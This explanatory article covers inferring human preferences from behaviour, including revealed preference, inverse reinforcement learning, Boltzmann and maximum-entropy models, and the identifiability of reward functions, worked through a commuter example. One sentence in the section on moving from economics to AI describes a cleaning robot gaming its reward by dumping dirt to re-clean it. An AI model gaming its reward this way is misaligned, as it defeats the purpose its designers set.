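# Inferring human preferences from behaviour and surroundings, and the assumptions this requires

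## What is inferred, from what evidence, and why AI researchers want it

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, or from how they have changed their surroundings. Economists have practised it since the 1930s, mainly to explain and predict what people buy. AI researchers took it up in the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function (a numerical statement of what someone wants) from observed behaviour. They hoped to build machines that serve people without anyone having to write down in advance everything those people want. Both groups face the same problem, which is that an observer sees only actions, and an action depends on what the person wants, what they believe, which options they think of and how well they choose among them.

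Ann rides the bus to work every morning, although a tram also runs. She may prefer the bus. She may like trams better but wrongly believe that the tram drivers are on strike. She may never have noticed the tram, whose stop is round a corner she doesn't pass. Or she may have picked the bus in her first week at work, for a reason she has since forgotten, and kept taking it out of habit. Her trips look the same in all four cases, but an assistant that plans her travel should treat the cases differently. For example, it should leave a contented bus rider alone but tell a misinformed one that the trams are running.

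### Preferences, rewards and plans

A preference is a ranking of outcomes or options by how much a person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* describes it as a subjective, comparative evaluation. Ann can prefer the bus to the tram whether or not the bus is the better vehicle. To adapt the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want a fire or a shelter. Ann presumably prefers the bus because of what she expects from it, such as a seat and a punctual arrival. A preference between options therefore depends on beliefs about what each will lead to, unlike a preference between outcomes.

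A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If Ann prefers the bus commute to the tram and only the order matters, the bus can get 2 and the tram 1, or the bus 200 and the tram −5. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should settle for rankings.

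AI researchers usually describe a process that unfolds in steps, such as a commute, as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Ann's states might include "at the front door" and "at the bus stop at 8:12". Her actions include walking to either stop, waiting and boarding. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, such as a one in five chance that a bus comes within the next minute. The reward function is a step-by-step utility function that assigns a number to each action in each state, such as −1 for every minute of waiting and +20 for reaching work on time.

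A policy is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each state. Ann's policy, as far as anyone has seen, is to walk to the bus stop and board the first bus. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of preference inference in economics and machine learning, define the value of a policy as the expected value of the sum

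r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and β a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy makes this expected sum as large as possible.

People don't always manage that. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the part of an agent that turns a reward function into a policy, mistakes included, the planner. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. Ann's false belief about a strike, her ignorance of the tram and her habit would all be part of her planner. The observer sees π, or a sample of it, and wants to infer R.

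Step-by-step rewards cannot express everything a person might want. Littman, Precup, Singh and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no reward function of this kind. For example, suppose Ann cares only that she travels home the same way she came, whether by bus or tram. If her morning and evening choices get separate rewards that are added together, the two matching days (bus both ways, tram both ways) have the same combined total as the two mixed days, so the rewards cannot rank both matching days above both mixed days. One repair is to include the morning's choice in the evening's state, but whoever defines the states has then already made an assumption about what Ann could want.

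### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the inference its general form:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir treated inverse reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions. The probability of a reward function given the behaviour is proportional to the probability of the behaviour given that reward function, times the prior, which is how plausible the reward function was before the behaviour was observed.

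The term P(behaviour | R) is a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. The observer cannot get this model from watching Ann and has to supply it. A little arithmetic shows how much the inference depends on it.

Suppose the observer considers two reward functions, one that favours the bus and one that favours the tram, and starts at 50 per cent on each. Suppose also that every morning, independently, Ann takes the vehicle she prefers with probability 0.9. Five bus rides in a row then have probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, if she prefers the bus, and 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if she prefers the tram. The observer ends up more than 99.99 per cent sure that she prefers the bus. If the observer instead assumes that Ann chose once, on the first morning, with the same reliability, and has repeated that choice out of habit, five mornings carry no more information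 than one, and the observer is only 90 per cent sure. If the observer assumes that she has never noticed the tram, she would take the bus whichever she preferred, and the observer stays at 50 per cent however many rides it sees.

An observer who doesn't know which model is right has to average over them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann has never noticed the tram, whatever her tastes, and a 90 per cent chance that she chooses independently each day. After five mornings of bus rides, the probability that she prefers the bus is about 86 per cent. Further mornings without a tram ride lower that probability, and after sixty it is back to roughly 50 per cent. Someone who prefers the bus but takes the tram one day in ten would almost certainly have taken it by then, so Ann probably doesn't know the tram exists, and her bus rides reveal little about which she prefers.

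Armstrong and Mindermann write this averaging as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

with the sum running over possible planners p. Without a prior over planners, P(p), the left-hand side is undefined. Most work in AI avoids the problem by fixing a single planner, very often Boltzmann rationality, on which a person chooses better options exponentially more often, with some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves prove that when the planner is unknown, even complete knowledge of the policy and a taste for simple explanations leave the reward function open.

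The rule applies to any sort of evidence, including trips to work and a person's judgments about which of two video clips looks better. Such judgments take a lot of effort to collect. According to AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), someone had to make 750 of them to train one simulated cheetah to run. The monthly bus pass on Ann's hall table is also evidence, if the observer has a model of how it got there.

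### Revealed preference

Economists tried to infer preferences with fewer assumptions about the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Under this definition, if Ann takes the bus when she could have taken the tram, she has revealed a preference for the bus, and economists don't need to know what she was thinking.

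Such a definition is only useful if a person's choices are consistent, and Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference sets a minimum requirement for consistency. If a person chooses x when y is available, she must never choose y over x from any set of options that contains both. Suppose that on Monday Ann can take the bus or the tram, and she takes the bus. On Tuesday the city adds hire bicycles, and with all three available she takes the tram. She has violated the axiom, and no fixed ranking of the three options produces both choices.

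Some incoherent choices satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose Ann picks the bus over the tram one day, the tram over the bicycle on another, and the bicycle over the bus on a third. She never faces the same pair of options twice, so she never contradicts herself directly, but her choices form a cycle. According to notes from American University, Samuelson had left open whether his axiom captured everything that preference maximisation implies. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger one. The modern test is Afriat's theorem of 1967. As stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a set of purchases fits some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

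Passing the test shows that Ann behaves as if she were maximising something. It doesn't show what she wants, and failing it needn't mean that she is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers tea or cocaine. The guest breaks the weak axiom but is perfectly sensible, since he has learned something about his host from the new offer. The test also counts an option as available even if the chooser doesn't know that it is. The tram was available to Ann, but if she thought it was on strike, or had never seen it, the fact that she didn't take it isn't evidence about her tastes. Economists have mostly kept the tests without defining preferences as choices, because preferences are states of mind and inferring them from actions takes a further premise.

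### From economics to AI

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1, but badly for tasks whose reward nobody can state. A vacuum robot that earns points for each act of cleaning gets the most points by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Rawat and Rust give two other examples from the literature, training a robot to clean a table or to scramble an egg. Most people can do both tasks but would struggle to write a scoring rule for either.

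In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), Stuart Russell proposed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. He had a scientific reason, since the reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly, and a practical one, since a machine might learn a task better by first learning what the demonstrator wanted. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for picking one. Two of the algorithms need the whole policy. The third needs only a finite number of observed trajectories, which is all anyone would have of Ann. Because so many reward functions fit the same policy, Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb, which is to choose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives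 by the widest margin.

Econometricians had meanwhile developed nearly the same methods under the name dynamic discrete choice, also based on Markov decision processes. According to Rawat and Rust, the two fields differ mainly in how they solve the decision process, how they estimate preferences from the data, and why they want those preferences. Econometricians want to predict what people will do, and how well off they will be, after a change in government policy, while AI researchers want to train a machine.

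Some AI researchers want the machine to serve the person it observes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value alignment problem as a game in which the human's reward function scores both the human and the robot, but the robot does not know that function at the start. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, start from the same problem and stress that the usual methods make a strong assumption, that the person already acts close to optimally. Their counterexample is a viewer who tries many films before discovering that they love thrillers, while a recommendation system treats every early choice as if the viewer already knew what they liked.

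Researchers now also apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn an explicit reward from expert-written answers, using a small set of features of each answer and a classifier that separates the experts' answers from the model's own. Training on that reward improved models even after they had learned to imitate the experts' answers directly.

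### Why not simply copy the person

A machine could copy Ann without inferring what she wants. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats her trips as labelled examples and fits a policy to them. The situation is the input and her action is the label. This method doesn't assume that she acts rationally, or even that she acts for a reason. Inferring a reward function does require some assumption of this kind, so it needs an advantage over imitation to justify it.

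The main advantage of inferring a reward function is that it can transfer to new situations. Suppose the city closes Ann's bus line. A policy copied from her past behaviour would send her to a stop where no bus comes. A reward function that represents how much she minds walking, waiting and standing would still apply, and a machine could use it to compute her next-best option. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a worked example in which a policy moved directly into a new environment produces quite meaningless behaviour. Economists rely on transfer too. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then used them to compute how the market would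 respond to other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes what may be the largest application of inverse reinforcement learning, and one close to Ann's case. It reports that a reward function fitted to travellers' trips (110 million, by Rawat and Rust's count) improved route quality worldwide by 16–24 per cent.

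However, when a machine applies inferred preferences to new situations, it also carries over any errors in them. If Ann rides the bus because she believes the trams are on strike, and the machine concludes that she prefers buses, it will steer her away from trams in every city she visits.

A machine that knows the reward function may also do better than the person, whereas one that copies Ann reproduces her mistakes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to avoid this by treating the problem as a game. The machine picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function, from a family of candidates, under which that policy compares worst with the expert's. A machine that can copy the expert can always match the expert's performance, so its best policy is no worse than the expert's as long as the true reward function is in the family, and it may be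 much better. Suppose Ann always reaches the stop ten minutes early. If every candidate penalises waiting, leaving home later beats her policy under all of them. But perhaps she likes ten minutes of fresh air before the office. In that case the family doesn't include her true reward function, and leaving later isn't an improvement.

A reward function can also be much shorter than a policy. Suppose Ann's best choice depends on the minute she leaves (60 possibilities), the weather (5 kinds) and a delay of 0 to 20 minutes on each of the two lines. That makes 132,300 situations, and a policy written out in full needs an entry for each. A reward function might need only four numbers, for how much she dislikes a minute's walk, a minute's wait, getting wet and paying the fare. Estimating fewer numbers generally takes fewer observations.

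Copying also works less well on long tasks, because the copier learns only from situations the person got into. One mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the classic bound. For a task of T steps and an error rate of ε, the copier's total error can grow as T²ε. If a learner instead trains on the situations it reaches itself, and is given the right action in each, its total error can grow only as Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

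In newer theory, the gap between inferring a reward function and copying behaviour is smaller. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares the two methods in a world without chance events, where the assumed class of reward functions or policies contains the right one. The error of both shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of demonstrations, so inferring the reward function has the advantage when it is simpler to describe than the policy, and copying has the advantage when the policy is simpler. If Ann rides out of habit, without weighing minutes against fares, her policy can be written in one line, and copying is the better method for a machine that only has to repeat her commute.

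## Working back from choices to preferences

Preferences would be easiest to infer from someone who never made a mistake. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes such a person and looks for the reward functions under which everything they do is optimal.

### The optimality condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the value of following the person's policy from state s onwards. The policy is optimal if no departure from it pays. That is, for every state s and every action a that the person could have taken instead of their own action π(s),

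Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from Bellman's principle that an optimal policy always picks the action with the highest reward now plus discounted value later. The reward for the current state drops out, because the person gets it whatever they do.

V is a linear function of the rewards, so each untaken action in each state gives one linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy. A simplified version of Ann's commute has four states: home, on the bus, on the tram and at work. She makes only one choice, between the bus and the tram, so there is only one inequality. Because both vehicles get her to work, it reduces to R(bus) ≥ R(tram).

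A reward of zero in every state passes this test, because every V is then zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The same happens in any decision process, since all behaviour is optimal for someone who wants nothing. Rewards of 1 for the bus and 0 for the tram also pass, as do 1,000 and 0.

Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the widest margin excludes the zero reward if some other reward function gives a positive margin. It also turns the search into a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. But multiplying every reward by ten makes the margin ten times wider, so the programmer also has to cap the size of the rewards. Neither the cap nor the preference for wide margins is based on Ann's behaviour.

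A machine that only has to do as well as Ann doesn't need to know her true reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never finds that reward. It relies on features, which are measurable aspects of what happens, such as minutes of walking, minutes of waiting and the fare. If Ann's reward is a weighted sum of these features, any policy whose commutes have the same average walk, wait and fare as hers is exactly as good for her, whatever the weights are.

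Strict optimality leads to an implausible conclusion if Ann takes the bus two hundred times and the tram once. If nothing else about the morning has changed, the observer must infer both R(bus) ≥ R(tram) and R(tram) ≥ R(bus). The two are then equal, which means Ann doesn't care which she takes.

### Allowing for noise

Boltzmann rationality avoids this conclusion by giving every option some chance. A person facing options with rewards r(a) picks option a with probability

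P(a) = exp(λ r(a)) / Σ exp(λ r(a′))

This is the softmax formula, where λ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they get closer to always picking the better option.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from an assumption about how well people do on average. Suppose Ann's choices earn her, on average, some amount ε less than the best option would. Many sets of choice probabilities fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy tells the observer to use the most spread-out of them, measured by the entropy −Σ P(a) log P(a), since any other would build in something the observer doesn't know. Maximising entropy with the average reward held fixed means setting the derivative of

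−Σ P(a) log P(a) + λ Σ P(a) r(a) + μ Σ P(a)

to zero for each option, where λ and μ are the multipliers for the two constraints (the average reward is right, and the probabilities sum to one). This gives log P(a) = λ r(a) + a constant, which is the softmax formula. Each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one λ. With two options worth 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.27 means λ = 1, and a shortfall of 0.12 means λ = 2.

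The derivation is a reason to use the formula when the observer knows only the average shortfall. It isn't evidence that people choose this way.

Suppose the observer has two hypotheses about Ann, that the bus is one unit better than the tram or one unit worse, and gives them even odds. With λ = 1, she takes the vehicle she prefers with probability 0.731, and each bus ride multiplies the odds that she prefers the bus by e, about 2.72. After three rides the odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.953. With λ = 2, each ride multiplies the odds by e², so three rides bring them to 403 to 1, a probability of 0.9975. After the same three rides, the probability that she prefers the tram is therefore about nineteen times smaller with λ = 2 than with λ = 1.

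The value of λ also affects how strong a preference the observer infers. If Ann takes the bus on nine days out of ten, the formula implies that λ times the difference in reward is log 9, or about 2.2. The bus is then 2.2 units better if λ = 1 and 1.1 units better if λ = 2. Her choices determine only the product, so the observer can't tell whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

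### Choices that unfold over time

Most behaviour is a chain of choices in which early ones affect what is possible later. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the maximum entropy principle to whole routes, using noisy records of real driving. This works when the outcome of each action is certain. When chance plays a part, as with Ann's bus, a spread-out distribution over whole mornings also includes the randomness of the bus service, and the fitted model treats her as if she had some control over whether the bus is late. According to Rawat and Rust, this produces a bias towards risk-seeking.

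Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring only the randomness in the person's own actions (the causal entropy), with each action depending only on what the person has seen so far. Their method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected features match the observed ones. The multipliers on the matching constraints then serve as the reward function's weights.

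The solution comes from working backwards. At the last decision of the morning, the observer maximises expected reward plus entropy divided by λ. The best choice probabilities are the softmax ones, and the maximum is (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ r(a)). That number then stands for the future in the decision before it, and so on back to Ann's front door. In general,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

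V(s) = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(λ Q(s, a′))

where β is the discount factor. The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. Ordinary planning uses the highest Q in place of the logarithm of the sum, and as λ grows the two become the same.

Fitting the weights to data is then simple in principle. For a single choice with reward θ·f(a), where f lists the features, θ lists their weights and λ is set to 1, the log-probability of the observed action is θ·f(a) − log Σ exp(θ·f(a′)). Its gradient with respect to θ is

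f(a) − Σ P(a′) f(a′)

or the observed features minus the ones the model expects. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the same holds for whole sequences. Suppose Ann waits 12 minutes on an average morning, and the current weights predict 8. The model exaggerates how much she dislikes waiting. With a step size of 0.01, the algorithm moves the weight on a minute's wait from −0.30 to −0.26, solves the soft Bellman equation again, recomputes the expected features and repeats until they match.

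Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2010 method, maximum causal entropy, on the task of hovering a simulated helicopter. They generated five flights of 100 steps each by adding random disturbances to a good controller's actions. From these flights they learned one cost function with their own method and another with a margin method, which looks for costs under which the flights would be optimal. The margin method did badly because no cost function made those flights optimal. The controller built on the maximum causal entropy costs did at least as well as the flights it had learned from, and often better. However, the experimenters had added the noise at random themselves, and that kind of noise suits their method.

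### The economists' version

Economists reached the same formulas without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 model, as Rawat and Rust present it, option a is worth r(a) + ε(a) to the person. The term ε(a) is a taste shock, a passing influence that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. Ann may have a heavy bag one morning, which makes the shorter walk to the bus more attractive, and another morning she may have spotted a friend at the tram stop. She always takes the option with the higher total, so her choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

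If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, with scale σ, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. Ann takes the bus whenever the tram's shock exceeds the bus's shock by less than r(bus) − r(tram), which happens with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(bus) − r(tram)) / σ))

This is the softmax formula for two options, with λ = 1/σ. In 1987 John Rust extended the model to decisions over time to study when a bus company's maintenance chief replaced engines. If, given the state, each period's shocks are independent of the last period's, the value of behaving optimally satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The entropy term that AI researchers add to the reward equals the average shock to the chosen option.

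Researchers in the two fields can therefore fit the same model to the same data and still disagree about what the noise means. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, treats it as error, while economists treat it as part of what the person wants. The difference is important when a machine acts on Ann's behalf.

Suppose the bus is worth 1 to Ann, the tram is worth 0 and λ is 1, so that she takes the bus on 73 per cent of days. Her record of rides fits equally well whether her tram rides are mistakes or responses to taste shocks. If they are mistakes, she gets an average value of 0.73 a day by choosing for herself, and an assistant that always put her on the bus would raise that to 1. If they are responses to taste shocks, she takes the tram only on days when it suits her better, and her average is log(e + 1), or 1.31. The same assistant would then lower her average by 0.31.

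Both versions also make an odd prediction about similar options. If Ann values the bus and the tram equally, the softmax formula predicts that she will take each half the time. Now suppose the company paints half the buses blue, and the modeller counts red and blue buses as separate options. The formula gives each of the three options a third of her trips, so the tram's predicted share falls from a half to a third even though only the paint has changed. Routes through a city raise the same difficulty because so many of them share roads. In their review of travel models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list several corrections for overlapping routes, but add that a model can match people's routes without recovering their preferences.

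### Drivers' routes at the scale of a planet

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applies these methods to a decision process with 200 million states, each a stretch of road. The data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation. The largest reward function has 360 million adjustable numbers. Worldwide, drivers took exactly the fastest route on 39 per cent of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised exact matches to 43 per cent, and the learned reward function raised them to 50 per cent. The researchers could test routes for mopeds and scooters only in some regions, where exact matches rose from 45 to 56 per cent.

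Before the worldwide run, the researchers compared several behavioural models, including hand-tuned penalties and learned reward functions, in nine cities, among them Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. The hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7 per cent of car trips in those cities.

| Assumption about drivers | Exact matches, simple weighted sum of road features | Exact matches, neural network plus a separate number for each stretch of road |
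| --- | --- | --- |
| They always take the best route | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| They choose noisily at each turn, judging each option by the best route beyond it | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| They choose noisily, taking all later routes into account | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| They choose noisily for a limited number of turns, then take the best route | 45.5% | 50.3% |

With a simple reward function, assuming perfect drivers did no better than tuning by hand. Allowing for noise added about three percentage points, but the kind of noise made very little difference. A richer reward function added more than allowing for noise or changing the kind of noise.

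Some of that gain has little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the fitted reward function compensated with a large bonus on the gated stretch. The bonus improves directions, but it corrects a map error and doesn't show that drivers prefer that stretch. The researchers expect some of the learned rewards not to reflect users' true preferences. The trips also came from people with directions on their screens, so some of the apparent preferences may come from drivers following the app.

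Rawat and Rust describe a newer application by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who modelled how people read serialised fiction and included the text of each chapter in the state. To separate the reward of the current chapter from the expected reward of later ones, they assumed that quitting a story is worth exactly zero. They then computed that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones. Using the inferred preferences this way benefits the publisher, and readers may pay more.

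### Comparisons, corrections and commands

People reveal what they want in many ways besides carrying out a task from start to finish. Jeon and colleagues fit these into one formula by treating each kind of behaviour as a choice from a set of options the person could have chosen. Each option c stands for a course of action ψ(c) that the machine might take, and whose reward r the machine can evaluate. The person picks c with probability proportional to exp(λ r(ψ(c))).

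| What the person does | Options they chose from | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing it | Itself |
| Compares two courses of action | The two on offer | Itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Gives a command | Every command they could have given | An even mixture of all the courses of action that obey it |
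| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

A machine interprets a command differently when it considers what else the person could have said. If Ann tells her assistant "not the tram", it could obey her by cancelling her trip. But she could have said she wanted to stay at home, so the formula treats her not saying so as evidence that she still wants to go. The machine has to guess most of these option sets, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

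Their formula can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities, provided each piece is independent of the others once the reward is known. In simulations on small grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative when the machine knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning it. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the kind of feedback as a choice too. If someone hits the off switch instead of giving the robot a gentle push, that suggests the robot was about to do something quite bad.

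With two options, the formula becomes

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ (r₁ − r₂)))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Developers of language models use it to learn from human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The developers fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. With λ set to 1, scores of 2 and 0.5 imply that raters will prefer the first answer about 82 per cent of the time. The points above about noise also apply here. If raters split 82 to 18, the fitted gap is 1.5 whether they found the answers close in quality or saw a large difference but judged it carelessly.

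### When the person knows they are being watched

So far, Ann has acted as if nobody were learning from her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning drops that assumption and models a game in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows at first. In this game, the person may do better by teaching the machine than by doing what is best at the moment.

Suppose Ann prefers the bus to the tram by the equivalent of four minutes of waiting. Her new assistant thinks it equally likely that she prefers the tram by the same amount. It will watch her choice this morning and then book her next twenty commutes, when the waits for the bus and tram will be equal. This morning a tram is at the stop, and the next bus is ten minutes away. If Ann thinks only about today, she takes the tram. Someone who preferred trams would do the same, so the assistant learns nothing and has an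 even chance of booking the wrong vehicle all twenty times. On average, she loses the equivalent of 40 minutes of waiting. If she waits for the bus instead, she loses the equivalent of six minutes today, but the assistant can infer that she prefers the bus, because someone who preferred the tram would not wait.

The lesson works only if the assistant knows that Ann is teaching. If it assumed she was choosing optimally on an ordinary morning, it would conclude that the bus is worth at least ten minutes of waiting to her, because she waited that long. It would then let a tram go by whenever a bus was nine minutes away, and Ann would lose the equivalent of five minutes each time.

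## What choices leave open when the decision rule is known

An observer who could watch Ann forever would learn exactly how often she takes the bus in each situation and how often each vehicle runs late. Suppose the observer also has the right model of her behaviour, including how noisily she chooses (λ), how much she discounts the future (β) and what she believes about the buses (which real observers rarely know). Only her reward function is then unknown, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that her behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to determine it.

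With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so a policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in total. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

### Harmless differences

Some of this freedom is harmless. With β = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every action in every state raises the value of every policy by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so the policies keep the same ranking. This holds only if Ann can't change how long the process lasts. If rewards stopped when she reached work, a large enough bonus for every minute before that would make never arriving her best policy.

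Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An observer can work out the scale of the rewards only by knowing λ, but doesn't need the scale to find the best policy.

### Moving rewards around

Other differences are more serious. Suppose Ann has a strict boss. If she gets to work on time, she starts the next day on good terms with the boss, and if she is late, she starts it in trouble. The bus is on time on 90 per cent of mornings and the tram on 70 per cent. This decision process has two states, good terms and trouble, and two actions. Ann doesn't care which vehicle she rides, but each day that she starts on good terms is worth 10 to her, and each day in trouble is worth 0. With β = 0.9 and λ = 1, the bus is better for her by

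0.9 × (0.9 − 0.7) × 10 = 1.8

and by the softmax formula she takes it on 86 per cent of mornings.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, changes the reward function but not the behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

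Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms come to

(βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + β(βΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + β²(βΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The βΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the β²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same whatever Ann does next.

If good terms have a potential of 10 and trouble has a potential of 0, the shaped reward function no longer gives Ann 10 for each day on good terms. Instead, it gives her 9 for each punctual trip the day before. She gets her reward a day early, discounted exactly as she would discount it herself, so she has no reason to act differently.

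Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define another such change, S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. After the shaping, a bus ride gives a reward of 9 with probability 0.9, for an average of 8.1, and a tram ride averages 6.3. A flat 8.1 for every bus ride and 6.3 for every tram ride, punctual or late, would lead to the same choices. Subtracting the harmless constant 6.3 from every reward leaves 1.8 for a bus ride, 0 for a tram ride and nothing for the boss's opinion. These rewards describe an Ann who simply likes buses, and we couldn't distinguish her from the Ann who cared only about her boss's opinion using any record of her commutes.

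S′-redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen. If Ann's bus never crashes, her behaviour fits both a reward function under which she would hate a crash and one under which she would love it.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. This result holds under maximum causal entropy, and under Boltzmann rationality in its strict sense, where a person ignores the noise in their own later choices. Reward functions that produce the same policy under either model also rank all policies in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless for a machine that acts in the environment where it learned, if the behavioural model is right.

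If Ann never makes a mistake, her behaviour reveals less. For any choice of values ψ(s), one for each state, her behaviour fits every reward function under which each action she takes is worth exactly ψ(s), counting the discounted value of where it leads, and every other action is worth less. (This assumes that she at least occasionally takes every action that ties for best.) Her behaviour doesn't show how much less the other actions are worth. If she always takes the bus when a tram and a hire bicycle are also available, the observer can't tell which of those two she likes better. The observer could tell if her choices were noisy, because she would sometimes take each of them. The observer therefore relies on Ann's noise to rank the options she rarely takes, and the ranking is only as good as the observer's model of that noise.

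### A reward function that always fits

Cao and colleagues describe every reward function over states and actions that fits a given policy under the maximum causal entropy model. Choose any function v(s) on the states. There is then exactly one fitting reward function under which v(s) is the value of being in state s:

r(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The simplest choice is v = 0. The reward is then the logarithm of the observed choice probability, divided by λ. Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation gives each state a value of (1/λ) log Σ π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Since every state has value zero, only the immediate reward affects the person's choice, and the softmax formula returns the observed probabilities.

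With λ = 1, this recipe gives Ann a reward of log 0.86, or −0.15, for the bus and log 0.14, or −1.95, for the tram. The reward for the bus is 1.8 higher, the same difference as for the Ann who likes buses.

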